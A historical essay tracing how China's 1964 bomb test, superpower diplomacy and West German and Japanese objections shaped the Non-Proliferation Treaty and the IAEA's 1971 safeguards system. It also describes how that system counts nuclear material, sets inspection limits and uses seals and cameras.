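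Technical data that the US Air Force collected after the explosion showed that the device contained highly enriched uranium. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) describes how this startled officials in Washington. The uranium came from Lanzhou, but the State Department's analysts did not believe that the plant had been running long enough to make it. They also found it hard to imagine that the Soviet Union would have supplied it. By late November the Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded that Lanzhou was the source. The Americans had located the plant but misjudged what was happening inside it, which overhead photographs could not show but an inspector could have seen.

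The Soviet Union had helped start this program. Nikita Khrushchev agreed in 1954 to help China develop nuclear energy because he needed Mao Zedong's support in a power struggle at home, according to *Between aid and restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012). The Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 alarmed Soviet leaders, and in June 1959 Khrushchev withdrew a promise to give China a bomb as a teaching model. By August 1960 he had recalled all the Soviet specialists working on the weapons program, but this was too late to stop it. Later that year a State Department intelligence officer wrote that China could eventually build a bomb without further help.

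Officials in the Kennedy administration discussed attacking the Chinese plants, possibly together with the Soviet Union. A State Department study of April 1964 advised against it, partly because bombers might miss some of the facilities. This worry was sensible, given how badly American analysts misjudged Lanzhou.

### The Gilpatric Committee

Most American analysts expected China to be cautious with its few bombs, and were more worried about its neighbors. *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT* (Miller, 2015) points out that China was the first country in Asia to test a nuclear weapon. It was also poor, which suggested that many other countries could do the same.

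The US government had not decided whether it would oppose all of them. In June 1964 the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, asked whether anyone had seriously considered giving India nuclear weapons if China got them. Even after the test, Rusk could imagine situations in which it might be desirable for India or Japan to have their own. In November President Lyndon Johnson appointed a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, to examine the question more closely.

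The committee, officially the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, reported on January 21, 1965. Its members had started with different opinions but agreed unanimously that the United States should oppose the spread of nuclear weapons, even to friendly countries. They expected that if India or Japan built a bomb, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would follow, and then Germany and other European countries. They thought this might begin within months.

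The committee recommended a worldwide treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, a ban on all nuclear tests, and nuclear-free zones in Latin America and Africa. It also proposed separate offers and threats for individual countries. India, for example, would get protection against nuclear attack, help with prestigious scientific projects and support for a larger role at the UN, but the United States would reconsider its aid if India decided to build a bomb. The committee wanted a bigger budget and broader duties for the IAEA, and pressure on all countries, including the Soviet bloc, to accept its safeguards. It did not think other countries would go without nuclear weapons indefinitely while the superpowers kept building more, so it called for agreements to stop making fissile material for weapons, freeze the number of missiles and bombers, and then cut them, perhaps by 30%.

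Johnson thanked the committee in public but kept its report secret. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting quotes his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who told him that Rusk had "real doubts" and that he would probably want to reserve his position. The White House never formally issued the order the committee had drafted to carry out its program. In June 1965, however, Johnson told the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which favored the committee's approach, to prepare a program of its own.

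Miller cites research suggesting that Johnson accepted the report in his actions, though not in his words. This is fair of the treaty, but Johnson did much less about the limits the committee wanted on the superpowers themselves. His presidency ended without a ban on underground tests or an agreement to stop making fissile material for weapons.

### From the UN resolution to the treaty

Ireland had first proposed a treaty in the late 1950s, and the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea in 1961. American and Soviet diplomats then discussed one but could not agree because of the Multilateral Force, an American plan for NATO allies to jointly control a fleet armed with nuclear missiles. American officials hoped a share in the fleet would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, but Soviet officials thought it would bring West Germany closer to having one. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin,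 told Rusk in August 1962 that "Germany is the number one problem."

On November 19, 1965, the General Assembly voted 93 to none, with five abstentions, to call for negotiations on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. Resolution 2028 called for a text with no loopholes that would let any country spread these weapons, directly or indirectly, which raised the question of whether allies could share them. It also called for an acceptable balance between the obligations of countries with nuclear weapons and those without.

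A committee of eighteen nations negotiated the treaty in Geneva, but American and Soviet diplomats settled much of it informally, sometimes while hiking in the nearby mountains, according to Roehrlich. By the end of 1966 they had a tentative agreement. The United States gave up the Multilateral Force and instead offered its allies a Nuclear Planning Group, where they could discuss nuclear policy without owning nuclear weapons. The NPT opened for signature on July 1, 1968, and came into force on March 5, 1970.

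The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. There were five: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to acquire any and accept comprehensive safeguards, which cover all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members that can supply it promise to cooperate. Every member promises to negotiate in good faith toward nuclear disarmament.

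The treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to give up the bomb at once and let inspectors check, while the nuclear powers' disarmament promise had no deadline and no inspections to verify it. But its civilian terms were generous, since any member could enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel under safeguards. Documents in the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008) show that American officials warned that a country could legally reach what they called "nuclear pregnancy" and then leave the treaty and quickly build a bomb.

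### Did China's test cause the treaty?

Miller argues that fear that the Chinese test would set off a chain of new nuclear powers turned the United States against all proliferation. Earlier presidents had opposed it selectively. Eisenhower was willing to help some allies get nuclear weapons, and Kennedy offered missiles to Britain and France. In June 1963 American intelligence expected India and Japan not to build nuclear weapons even if China tested a bomb. After the test, Gilpatric warned that an exception for India could lead to bombs in Pakistan, Egypt and then Israel. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, had supported a shared nuclear force for Asia but came to agree with Gilpatric. In June 1966 Johnson told his advisers that a treaty was urgent because India might decide to build a bomb.

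The dates complicate this argument. Rusk said in December 1963, ten months before the test, that American interest in a treaty was "95%" because of China. The US State Department's *Draft Position Paper* of August 1964 already recommended a treaty and a stronger IAEA. Miller answers that officials were anticipating the test, which is reasonable, since they knew it was coming. But in that case the cause was the Chinese weapons program, and the test mainly added urgency.

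The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made the superpowers readier to cooperate, and they agreed on a partial test ban the following year. But it did not change the American policy that stood in the way of a treaty. Kennedy offered missiles to Britain two months after the crisis and to France soon afterward, and his administration kept pressing for the Multilateral Force. Johnson's outlook does not explain the change in policy either. According to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), reducing the risk of nuclear war was his top foreign policy goal when he took office. Yet Miller finds that he was at first even more committed to the Multilateral Force than Kennedy had been.

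China's test came too late to be the original cause of Soviet support for safeguards, which Emelyanov had announced 16 months earlier. Fischer gives some weight to better relations after the Cuban crisis and to regret over the help given to China, but has "no doubt" that the underlying reason was West Germany's growing nuclear program. Roland Timerbaev, a Soviet diplomat, recalled that by 1963 or 1964 his country had become "more Catholic than the Pope" about safeguards. Roehrlich also connects this attitude with fear of both West Germany and China.

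West Germany also mattered more than China to the terms of the treaty, because the Soviet Union would not sign one that allowed the Multilateral Force. The plan for the force was already in trouble when Johnson dropped it. Kennedy had privately called it a façade, and by November 1965 West German leaders could see that it was not going to happen. Johnson's decision therefore doesn't show clearly how much the United States was willing to give up for a treaty to limit proliferation.

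The Chinese bomb best explains why the United States wanted a treaty that covered its friends as well as its enemies, but it does not explain why the Soviet Union wanted one. Without the Chinese bomb, the two governments might still have made a deal to keep West Germany from getting nuclear weapons, though probably later and with less pressure on countries such as India.

China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992, and India has never joined. West Germany signed in 1969 but refused to ratify until it knew what the inspectors would be allowed to see.

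## West German and Japanese objections to inspection

The NPT would have meant little without West Germany and Japan, which had the industry to build a bomb but had not. Both governments signed the treaty but delayed ratifying it for more than five years while they bargained over inspection.

### The dispute over Article III

American and Soviet diplomats found Article III, on safeguards, the hardest part of the treaty to settle. The Soviet Union wanted IAEA inspectors in West Germany. The West German government wanted Euratom to do the inspections and did not want to admit IAEA inspectors who might be Soviet citizens. Bunn (2006), who led the working-level talks for the United States, recalls the dispute in *Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article*. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg seemed ready to accept some outside inspection for the sake of a treaty. Italy sided with West Germany,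 and France took no part. The Soviet Union did not ask for inspections in France, which already had nuclear weapons, because it refused to open its own civilian plants.

The first American draft, in August 1965, avoided the choice by saying that countries would "cooperate in facilitating" the use of IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards." Euratom's members could have kept their existing safeguards, and the wording did not clearly oblige any country to accept inspectors.

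The deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency then suggested a division of labor modeled on company accounts. Euratom's inspectors would act like a firm's own bookkeepers, and the IAEA's like the outside accountants who check the books from time to time. Euratom could keep its inspectorate, and the Soviet Union would get some assurance from people who did not work for West Germany's allies. Some Euratom experts were interested and others were opposed, so the members gave no common answer. On August 24, 1967, the American and Soviet delegations presented identical drafts of the treaty with Article III missing. (Bunn puts this in 1966. The later date comes from the West German government's own history of the negotiations, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zu dem Vertrag vom 1. Juli 1968* (1973).)

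Timerbaev, who was on the Soviet delegation, suggested a compromise under which countries could accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states." The phrase did not mention Euratom, but it let Euratom's members sign one joint agreement under which the IAEA would check Euratom's work. Neither delegation had permission to offer this, so Bunn's team reported the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviet team reported it to Moscow as an American one. The head of the American delegation told Rusk privately what had really happened.

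After further changes at the request of NATO allies, the two governments presented the complete article on January 18, 1968. It requires each country without nuclear weapons to negotiate a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Inspectors may check only that the material does not go into nuclear explosives, and they must avoid hampering economic or technological development. The article also bars treaty members from exporting nuclear material or specialized equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material. Euratom's members imported nuclear fuel, so they could not put off an agreement forever. West German officials had the "guillotine" clause removed from an earlier version. It would have applied IAEA safeguards automatically if Euratom missed the deadline.

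The American delegate explained the same day that, under the article, the IAEA should use Euratom's existing records and inspections to avoid duplicating work, provided it could satisfy itself that no material was going into weapons. This established that the IAEA would check Euratom's accounts, but not how far it could rely on Euratom's own work. The two sides argued about that for another five years.

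### The espionage objection

The most concrete West German complaint was that inspection would expose industrial secrets. Hughes (1967), who headed the State Department's intelligence bureau, set out the argument for Rusk on March 1, 1967, in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty*. He attributed it to two conservative members of parliament, Erik Blumenfeld and a deputy named Guttenberg, and to various scientists. They feared that IAEA inspectors from communist countries would use their visits to spy on nuclear technology. Werner Marx, a defense expert in the Christian Democratic party, worried that the Soviet Union might hold back West German research by claiming that civilian projects were secretly meant for weapons.

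Hughes did not list the secrets at risk. In *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), the IAEA adviser von Baeckmann recalls that industrial countries worried about proprietary information and the confidentiality of their contracts. An inspector who follows material through a plant learns how much the plant handles, how much it loses and possibly whose fuel it is. The IAEA's Statute allows access to all places, data and people, so an inspector could also study the equipment. West German companies hoped to sell nuclear technology abroad, and a competitor could have used any of this information. The companies also expected inspection to cost them money that American and British rivals would not have to spend.

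Western officials replied that a country could refuse any particular inspector and that inspection procedures left no opportunity for espionage. They also suggested relying on Euratom's inspectors for a transitional period, or sending joint teams. Governments had indeed been able to refuse inspectors since 1961, but this would only keep a Soviet inspector out of the plant. Other officials in Vienna might still read what a Swiss or Canadian inspector had reported. The assurance about procedures was based on little experience. According to Fischer, the IAEA did not inspect a reprocessing plant until August 1967.

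American officials also told the West Germans that the Soviet Union would not mind dropping the safeguards article. This is hard to reconcile with Bunn's account, in which the Soviets insisted on IAEA inspection. Perhaps Soviet diplomats preferred no article to one that left the inspection of West Germany to Euratom.

### Status, distrust and a European nuclear force

Hughes judged that the industrial objections were specific and sincere but were not the main reason for the opposition. He thought the strongest feelings were about status. Many West Germans believed the treaty would leave their country permanently inferior to Britain and France. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, complained that it would "institutionalize inequality" among the main European countries.

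Distrust of the superpowers made this worse. West Germans had long worried that the United States and the Soviet Union would make a deal behind their backs, and the negotiations looked like one. The American and Soviet delegations had agreed on the articles about nuclear weapons before the West German government received the text in December 1966. Shortly before, American officials had been urging West Germany to join the Multilateral Force.

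Some conservatives also wanted to keep open the possibility of a joint European nuclear force. As many as 70 Christian Democratic members of parliament may have opposed the treaty partly for this reason. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister, called the treaty a "super-Yalta," after the 1945 conference at which the wartime Allies discussed the future of Europe. The American embassy suspected that a few critics did not want to rule out a West German bomb. West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and its defense minister, Gerhard Schröder, said in 1969 that national production of such weapons was not at issue.

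In April 1967 the United States gave its allies a legal interpretation that addressed part of this concern. Under the interpretation, if Western Europe became a federal state with control of its own defense, that state could inherit the nuclear weapons of a member such as France, but the treaty would still forbid France to hand weapons to a looser group of allies. American diplomats showed the interpretation to the Soviet Union, which accepted it without comment.

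Later events mostly support Hughes's view. Article III met several of the industrial complaints in January 1968, but the West German cabinet still could not agree to sign. According to the Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, Strauss told colleagues that summer that he would break up his party's parliamentary alliance with the Christian Democrats if the government prepared to sign. Opponents continued to argue mainly about control of nuclear weapons. Willy Brandt, who had supported the treaty as foreign minister, became chancellor after the September 1969 election, and West Germany signed on November 28.

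But the industrial objection was more than a pretext. Even Brandt's government, which wanted the treaty, would not ratify it without a satisfactory agreement between Euratom and the IAEA. Euratom's five members without nuclear weapons had settled on this condition in July 1968. Bunn points out that this gave them leverage over the detailed inspection rules, because they could stay out of the treaty if they disliked the result. West Germany took so long to sign because of the deeper motives, but its delay in ratifying had more to do with the terms of inspection.

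### Japan's demand for equality

Japan, the first country to come under IAEA safeguards, did not object to the agency's inspectors in principle, but its government objected to being inspected on worse terms than its competitors.

In 1969 Japan argued for equality with the United States and the other nuclear-armed states, according to diplomatic papers reported by The Japan Times. The United States resisted strongly, so Japan made a more realistic demand, for the same treatment as Euratom. Japan had a commercial reason for this demand. If Euratom's staff did most of the inspecting in West Germany, a Japanese company might face more visits from IAEA inspectors than its West German rival did.

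When Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on February 3, 1970, its government named nuclear disarmament, the security of countries without nuclear weapons, and equality in the civilian use of nuclear energy as its three concerns. It said that before ratifying, it would take care that its agreement with the IAEA was not substantially worse than those of other countries, especially Euratom's members.

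Japanese critics raised the secrecy objection too. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *Outline of Arguments For and Against Japan's NPT Ratification* (1974) cites Nozawa, a professor at the Tokyo Institute of Technology, among others, as saying that safeguards would leak industrial secrets and hold back the nuclear industry. The ministry replied that inspection under the NPT would be simpler than Japan's existing inspections and would protect secrets better. Staying out of the treaty would not have kept inspectors away, because almost all of Japan's nuclear material was already under IAEA safeguards through agreements with supplier countries. The ministry also listed the nuclear industry among the supporters of ratification, even though the secrets at stake were the industry's own. The companies needed foreign fuel and technology, and they thought both would be easier to get if Japan joined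 the treaty.

Under Article III, formal negotiations with the IAEA would have started an 18-month deadline for bringing an agreement into force. To avoid this, the Japanese government held what both sides called preliminary negotiations from 1972. In November 1973 the IAEA agreed in principle to inspect Japan by the same methods and with the same effort as Euratom, if Japan set up a comparable inspection system.

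This removed the main obstacle, but some politicians and others still opposed the treaty, calling it unequal or wanting Japan to keep the freedom to build a bomb. The Japanese Foreign Ministry's *On Japan's Ratification of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (1975) answered that this freedom was useless as a bargaining chip because Japan could not realistically use it, and that a country could leave the treaty with three months' notice in an emergency. It also warned that Japan bought most of its enriched uranium from the United States, whose contracts since 1971 had allowed it to stop deliveries that conflicted with its NPT obligations. India's nuclear test in 1974 added to the urgency. Japan ratified the treaty on June 8, 1976.

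### Measuring at strategic points

Meanwhile, West German engineers led by Wolf Häfele and Karl Wirtz at the nuclear research center in Karlsruhe had been working on a way to inspect a plant without seeing most of it. Fischer reports that people at the time credited them with many of the ideas in the new safeguards system. One of these ideas was already in the treaty's preamble, where members support safeguarding the flow of nuclear material with instruments "at certain strategic points."

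The IAEA paid the Karlsruhe center to work out what this would mean for a reprocessing plant. The problem was hardest there because reprocessing separates plutonium from the fuel and the chemistry is commercially valuable. In *Development of Safeguards Procedures for a Reprocessing Plant*, Hagen, Nentwich and colleagues (1970) expected West Germany's spent fuel to contain about 20 tonnes of plutonium by 1980, or 2,500 significant quantities by the IAEA's present figure. They based their plan on the center's plant, which could process 40 tonnes of uranium fuel a year.

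The plan has three strategic points, chosen so that inspectors can collect everything they need there without disturbing the operators. The first is the hall where spent fuel arrives. Inspectors check the seals on the shipping containers there, and count and identify the fuel assemblies. The second is an inspection room outside the chemical area, together with a place in the plant's laboratory where inspectors receive samples. Instruments in the plant send their readings to this room. The third is the area where the plant bottles and stores its uranium and plutonium and handles its waste. Inspectors verify what comes out there. The extraction stages, where the plant separates and purifies the plutonium, stay closed to inspectors. Inspectors can do material accountancy without knowing how the process works, because they need only the amounts going in, coming out and still inside.

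This makes the measurement at the start very important. The dissolved fuel flows into an input tank, where inspectors first learn how much plutonium it contains. An operator could cheat by drawing off solution while the tank was filling. The level would keep rising as long as more came in than went out, so a level gauge alone would not reveal the theft. Hagen and colleagues therefore put flow indicators on nearly all the pipes connected to the tank and a television camera beside it. An operator could also give inspectors a sample from a weaker solution to make the plutonium content look too low. The plan includes more indicators on the sampling lines to detect this.

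The Karlsruhe plan shows that inspectors did not have to trust the operator in order to protect its secrets. But the plan needed a lot of equipment, some of which the engineers still had to develop, and an inspection room that did not yet exist. The engineers estimated the cost at about 3% of the cost of reprocessing, much of it for chemical analysis. They also had to protect the cables between the instruments and the inspection room from tampering. Designers of checks on AI data centers also have to measure what goes on inside without exposing a company's secrets.

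### The secrecy clauses

The objections most affected INFCIRC/153, the model for comprehensive safeguards agreements, which a committee of IAEA members drafted in 1970 and 1971. Euratom's members pressed for narrower access, while the United States, the Soviet Union, Canada and most of Eastern Europe wanted inspectors to have broad rights, including the right to verify independently that nobody had diverted material.

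The IAEA's *Agreement Between the Government of Japan and the International Atomic Energy Agency* follows the model and allows the agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If Japan considers a plant's design especially sensitive, inspectors must study the drawings in Japan and leave them there. The agency must take "every precaution" to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It may not pass on what it learns to any other government or company, and within the agency only the Board and staff who need the information for safeguards may see it. These rules were a better answer to the espionage objection than the veto on individual inspectors because they also covered the reports that reached Vienna, but they depend on the staff following them.

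The veto carried over from the earlier system. If repeated refusals get in the way of inspections, the Director General can take the matter to the Board. Fischer notes that a government acting in bad faith can turn away any inspector who is too curious.

Euratom's members won two other limits. Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 apply to nuclear material and no longer to plants and equipment as such, and inspectors may go only to strategic points agreed in advance during routine inspections. The other side got a broad definition of those points, which must include every place the agency needs to reach to do its job. Inspectors have in effect free access when they first check a country's declared stock. The agency can also ask for a special inspection, which has no fixed limit on where inspectors may go and can proceed if the country agrees or the Board decides the matter is urgent.

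Japan proposed that the IAEA verify only that each country was running its control system, without checking the results. The committee rejected this and decided that the IAEA would verify the findings of the national or regional system, partly through its own "independent measurements and observations." The right to make these measurements was probably the most important one the agency kept, because a government that falsified its records could not be sure of deceiving inspectors who took their own samples.

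### Inspections in countries with nuclear weapons

Better secrecy clauses could not resolve the complaint about unfair competition, because Article III exempted the nuclear-armed states. To address this, President Johnson offered on December 2, 1967, to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those directly important to national security. He said that the United States was not asking anyone to accept safeguards that it was "unwilling to accept ourselves." Britain made a similar offer two days later.

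West Germany attached great importance to these promises when it signed the treaty. The British agreement came into force in 1978 and the American one in 1980. France and the Soviet Union later made narrower offers, covering only material or plants that they selected.

The IAEA never had the money to inspect everything it was offered. Early proposals called for between a fifth and a third of the effort that full safeguards would need, with a focus on advanced plants and those facing international competition, but the agency did not reach even that. According to von Baeckmann's figures for 1986, it did about 900 days of inspection work in the four nuclear-armed countries and about 7,400 in countries without nuclear weapons. In the United States, inspectors visited only one fuel factory and two power reactors. A nuclear-armed state could also take material out of safeguards simply by giving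 notice.

These inspections could not reveal whether the United States or Britain was making bombs, which both did openly. They also did little to even out the burden of inspection, because IAEA inspectors never visited most American plants. Von Baeckmann concedes that the inspections made no direct contribution to non-proliferation, but has "no doubt" that they helped persuade other countries to accept safeguards. That is plausible for West Germany and Japan, whose governments both cited the offers when they justified joining the treaty.

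### The Euratom and Japanese agreements

At the start of Euratom's own negotiations with the IAEA, its ministers demanded that Euratom apply the safeguards required by the NPT and that the IAEA make only spot checks to see that Euratom was doing it properly. The IAEA's team had not expected this demand. Nothing in the treaty supported it, and the IAEA refused. Euratom's negotiators later noticed that a clause in INFCIRC/153 referred to the "effectiveness" of a country's accounting system, while an earlier clause referred to "technical effectiveness." They argued that the IAEA therefore had to give Euratom credit for its political effectiveness as well. The IAEA did not accept what Fischer calls a "tortuous argument."

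Under the agreement of April 5, 1973, Euratom and the IAEA each apply their own safeguards. Euratom's inspectors spend more days at every plant than the IAEA's do, and a protocol coordinates their work to avoid unnecessary duplication. Japan obtained similar terms on the condition that its national inspectors became as technically effective and as independent in their work as Euratom's. This was demanding because Japan's inspectors answer to the government whose promise they are checking, rather than to an organization of several countries, as Euratom's do.

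IAEA officials said they had made these arrangements for technical and organizational reasons, an explanation Fischer calls "a convenient fiction." The IAEA made them because West Germany and Japan would not otherwise have ratified the treaty. But the explanation gave the agency a rule it could apply to everyone. Any country could ask for the same treatment if its own system was as good, though only Japan later did.

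The five Euratom members ratified the treaty together on May 2, 1975. Their agreement took effect in February 1977, but disputes over the detailed rules for important plants lasted until March 1979, nine years after the treaty came into force.

### What the concessions cost

The concessions allowed the IAEA to take its own measurements in every West German plant that held declared nuclear material. Its inspectors would otherwise have had almost no access. The Soviet Union had wanted this since the early 1960s, and there is no sign that the West German government would have agreed to it on the older, more intrusive terms. The nine-year delay was a real drawback, although Euratom's inspectors worked throughout.

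The bargain looks less good for Japan. IAEA inspectors already covered almost everything there, and the treaty gave them less access inside the plants than before. In return, Japan renounced nuclear weapons by treaty and accepted inspection of anything it might later build without foreign help. These commitments were probably worth more than the lost access, because Japan's industry was growing quickly and would have depended less on imports over time.

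The most serious problem was that the same terms were applied to everyone else. Western governments had at first planned two model agreements, one for single countries and one for groups such as Euratom, but soon found they could get agreement on only one. Limits that suited Western European industry therefore became the standard for every member of the treaty. Iraq, for example, received the same protection from intrusive inspection as West Germany, but had no regional body like Euratom inspecting it as well. Before the Gulf War of 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited only four of the 85 structures at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center, while some of the country's secret weapons work went on in the others.

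West Germany and Japan were only partly to blame for inspectors missing the undeclared work at Tuwaitha. The older item-specific rules would not have let inspectors search the rest of the site either, and INFCIRC/153 did let the IAEA request special inspections, though it had never used that power at an undeclared site before 1991. But the 1971 bargain got inspectors into the habit of visiting only agreed points in declared buildings, and that habit made a request for a special inspection look like an accusation.

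## The 1971 system for counting nuclear material

The NPT required safeguards on all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, but it did not specify how to carry them out. Roehrlich recounts that on the day the treaty came into force, the IAEA's Inspector General, Rudolph Rometsch, warned reporters not to expect the agency to start "spreading a net of safeguards over the whole world" the next Monday. The committee that decided how far inspectors could go inside West German and Japanese plants also had to work out what they would count there and how.

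### The Safeguards Committee

The Board created the Safeguards Committee in April 1970. *The History of the Starting Point* (Vestergaard, 2016) counts 82 sessions between June 1970 and March 1971, with about 50 countries represented. Any IAEA member could take part, so critics with little or no intention of signing the treaty, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, helped write the rules for countries that had signed. Japan had the most experience with inspections, and the Soviet delegates argued mostly from theory.

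In *Safeguards*, a 1971 collection of essays by five of the participants, West Germany's representative, Ungerer, recalls that the delegations wanted different things. He writes that a number of countries with little nuclear industry had already ratified the treaty and wanted a quick result. Some delegations on their side would have kept the rules of the 1960s. Countries with large industries wanted rules adapted to the treaty before they would ratify. Countries outside the treaty mainly wanted to avoid paying for it, and the committee in practice held developing countries' contributions at their 1971 level.

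The Board approved the committee's last report on April 20, 1971. The full text appeared the next year as the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), the formal title of INFCIRC/153. After the final session, the delegates sang a song in the lounge with the chorus "We agree!" But Ryukichi Imai, who worked for a Japanese power company, wrote in the same collection as Ungerer that delegates did not always understand the text in the same way. He thought much would depend on the detailed arrangements that the agency still had to make with each country.

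### Detecting diversion in time

Safeguards under INFCIRC/153 aim at "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and at deterring diversion through the risk of early detection. This covers diversion to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown," so the removal of a significant quantity of material from peaceful use counts as diversion even if nobody can show where it went.

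An earlier draft covered only measuring how much material was unaccounted for. In *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture*, Bytchkov and Carlson explain that the negotiators preferred the broader wording because seals and cameras could also reveal a diversion.

The treaty refers to preventing diversion, but several delegates doubted that safeguards could do that. Sir Alex Baxter of Australia pointed out that the treaty was meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by any means, while safeguards covered only material in peaceful use. The Italian delegate added that inspectors could discover a diversion but could not stop it. The committee settled on the wording "detect and thereby deter." Such deterrence depends partly on things outside the IAEA's control, since a government that expected no penalty would have little reason to fear discovery.

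The committee did not say how much material was "significant" or how soon was "timely". The agency spent several years turning these words into numbers with the help of an advisory group of experts, and the Board received the first set in the safeguards report for 1977.

### The South African proposal

Many of the meetings dealt with how the IAEA would know where all of a country's material was. Myron Kratzer of the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted the agency to receive as much information as possible. He did not get his way, and the system relies mainly on what governments declare.

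South Africa proposed going further, so that inspectors would be "concerned solely with the material reported upon by the State" and with whatever the country later made from it. The agency would have had no right to ask about a store of plutonium that a government left out of its report. Otto Lendvai, the Hungarian delegate, objected that this meant "allowing the State to decide unilaterally what materials it wished to declare." Most of the other delegations also opposed the proposal, and it failed.

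Its defeat is good evidence that the drafters did not mean the IAEA to take declarations on trust. The final text also gives the agency a "right and obligation" to ensure that safeguards cover all nuclear material in peaceful activities. But the committee did not give inspectors a routine way to look for material missing from a declaration, and it deleted the definition of "verification" from the document's glossary. Bytchkov and Carlson find two aims in INFCIRC/153, to make sure that safeguards cover everything and to detect diversion, which in practice meant diversion from declared plants. Until 1991 the agency planned its inspections around detecting diversion. Undeclared material later became its most serious problem, in Iraq and elsewhere.

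### From the first report to a yearly inventory

The government of a country with a few reactors and a fuel factory, for example, begins by listing all the material it has to declare, as of the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect. It sends this initial report to the agency in Vienna within 30 days. The agency combines the entries into one inventory for the whole country, regardless of who supplied the material. Inspectors then check the report on site.

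Full accounting starts when uranium is pure enough to make into fuel or to enrich. Before that stage, including at the mine, governments only have to tell the agency about certain exports and imports. Ungerer counts this as a benefit for countries that only mine uranium, which avoid inspection altogether. Governments can also ask the agency to exempt small amounts, including up to ten tonnes of natural uranium, which is about one significant quantity by the agency's later figures.

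The government also sends design information for each plant, covering its purpose, capacity and general layout, the route nuclear material takes through it, and how the operator measures and records that material. For a new plant, this information is due as early as possible before nuclear material arrives. Inspectors can visit to check the building against its description.

The agency uses the design information to divide the country's plants into material balance areas, each a plant or part of one where people can measure all the nuclear material that enters, leaves or is inside. Smaller areas make it easier to see where a loss occurred, but they create more transfers to measure, so the agency may merge several into one. If a government asks, the agency can also draw a special area around a commercially secret process. The agency selects key measurement points within each area, usually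 where material enters, leaves or goes into storage.

The operator keeps the books for each area by batch, recording plutonium to the gram and, for enriched uranium, both the total weight and the weight of uranium-235. It must enter every change, including receipts, shipments, plutonium formed in a reactor, uranium used up in a reactor, measured waste and accidental losses. It must also record how its staff calibrated tanks and instruments, because a wrongly calibrated tank would put an error into every later entry. The operator must keep these records for at least five years.

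The government reports the changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur. If it suspects a loss above an agreed limit, or finds that someone could have removed material without permission, it must send a special report without delay.

The agency can calculate from the reports alone how much material each area should contain. The operator finds the actual amount by taking a physical inventory, normally at least once a year. In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the staff have to stop production and clean out the equipment, and ideally they turn what they find into a form they can measure accurately. This can take more than ten days. The government sends the result to Vienna within another 30 days.

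### What the inspectors check

Up to this point, all the figures come from the operator and the government. Kratzer wrote in 1971 that the IAEA could not run the accounts itself, because it lacked the resources and doing so would have intruded too much on the plants. The agency's inspectors check the accounts instead.

Inspectors first compare the government's reports with the plant's own records. At the measurement points they check the instruments and watch the staff take samples, to make sure each sample represents the whole batch. They receive duplicates, and sometimes extra samples, for the agency's own analysis of the plutonium. They can also test the plant's laboratory by having it analyze standard samples supplied by the agency. In 1986 the agency analyzed more than 1,000 samples, many of them at its laboratory in Seibersdorf, near Vienna.

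Inspectors rarely need to measure everything. Suppose a store holds 100 identical cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each. A thief could get a significant quantity, 8 kg, by emptying four cans. Inspectors who choose 52 cans at random have a 95% chance of including at least one of those four. But the thief could instead take 80 g from every can, and inspectors would then need an instrument precise enough to detect that 4% was missing. The agency therefore combines quick checks on many items with careful measurements of a few.

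At a reactor, inspectors mostly count. Fuel arrives in solid assemblies with serial numbers, and according to the IAEA's 1983 booklet, a spent assembly from the most common type of power reactor contains at most half a significant quantity of plutonium. Inspectors aim to notice if even one assembly is missing. Accounting is harder at plants that handle material in bulk, as powder, liquid or gas, because there are no separate items to count and every quantity has to be measured.

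INFCIRC/153 limits how much time inspectors can spend at a plant. It measures material in "effective kilograms," which give more weight to material that is easier to turn into a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one. For enriched uranium, the weight is multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of 4% reactor fuel counts as 1.6. A plant with no more than five effective kilograms gets at most one routine inspection a year. A larger reactor gets up to 50 inspector-days a year, although the agency can pool the allowance for all of a country's reactors. For large plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the ceiling is at least 450 inspector-days, enough for inspectors to be there continuously, and it rises with the amount of material.

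These plants normally get 24 hours' notice of a routine visit, and most others get a week. The agency may also make some of its routine visits without notice.

### Seals, cameras and time limits

Measuring plutonium is slow, and a measurement doesn't show what happens to the material after the inspector leaves. INFCIRC/153 calls material accountancy the measure "of fundamental importance" and adds containment and surveillance as complements. Containment uses walls, containers and seals to keep material in place, and surveillance mostly means cameras.

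After inspectors measure the contents of a container, they can seal it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they usually don't have to measure the contents again. Inspectors send the seals they remove to Vienna, where staff check them for tampering. The agency checked more than 10,000 seals in 1986.

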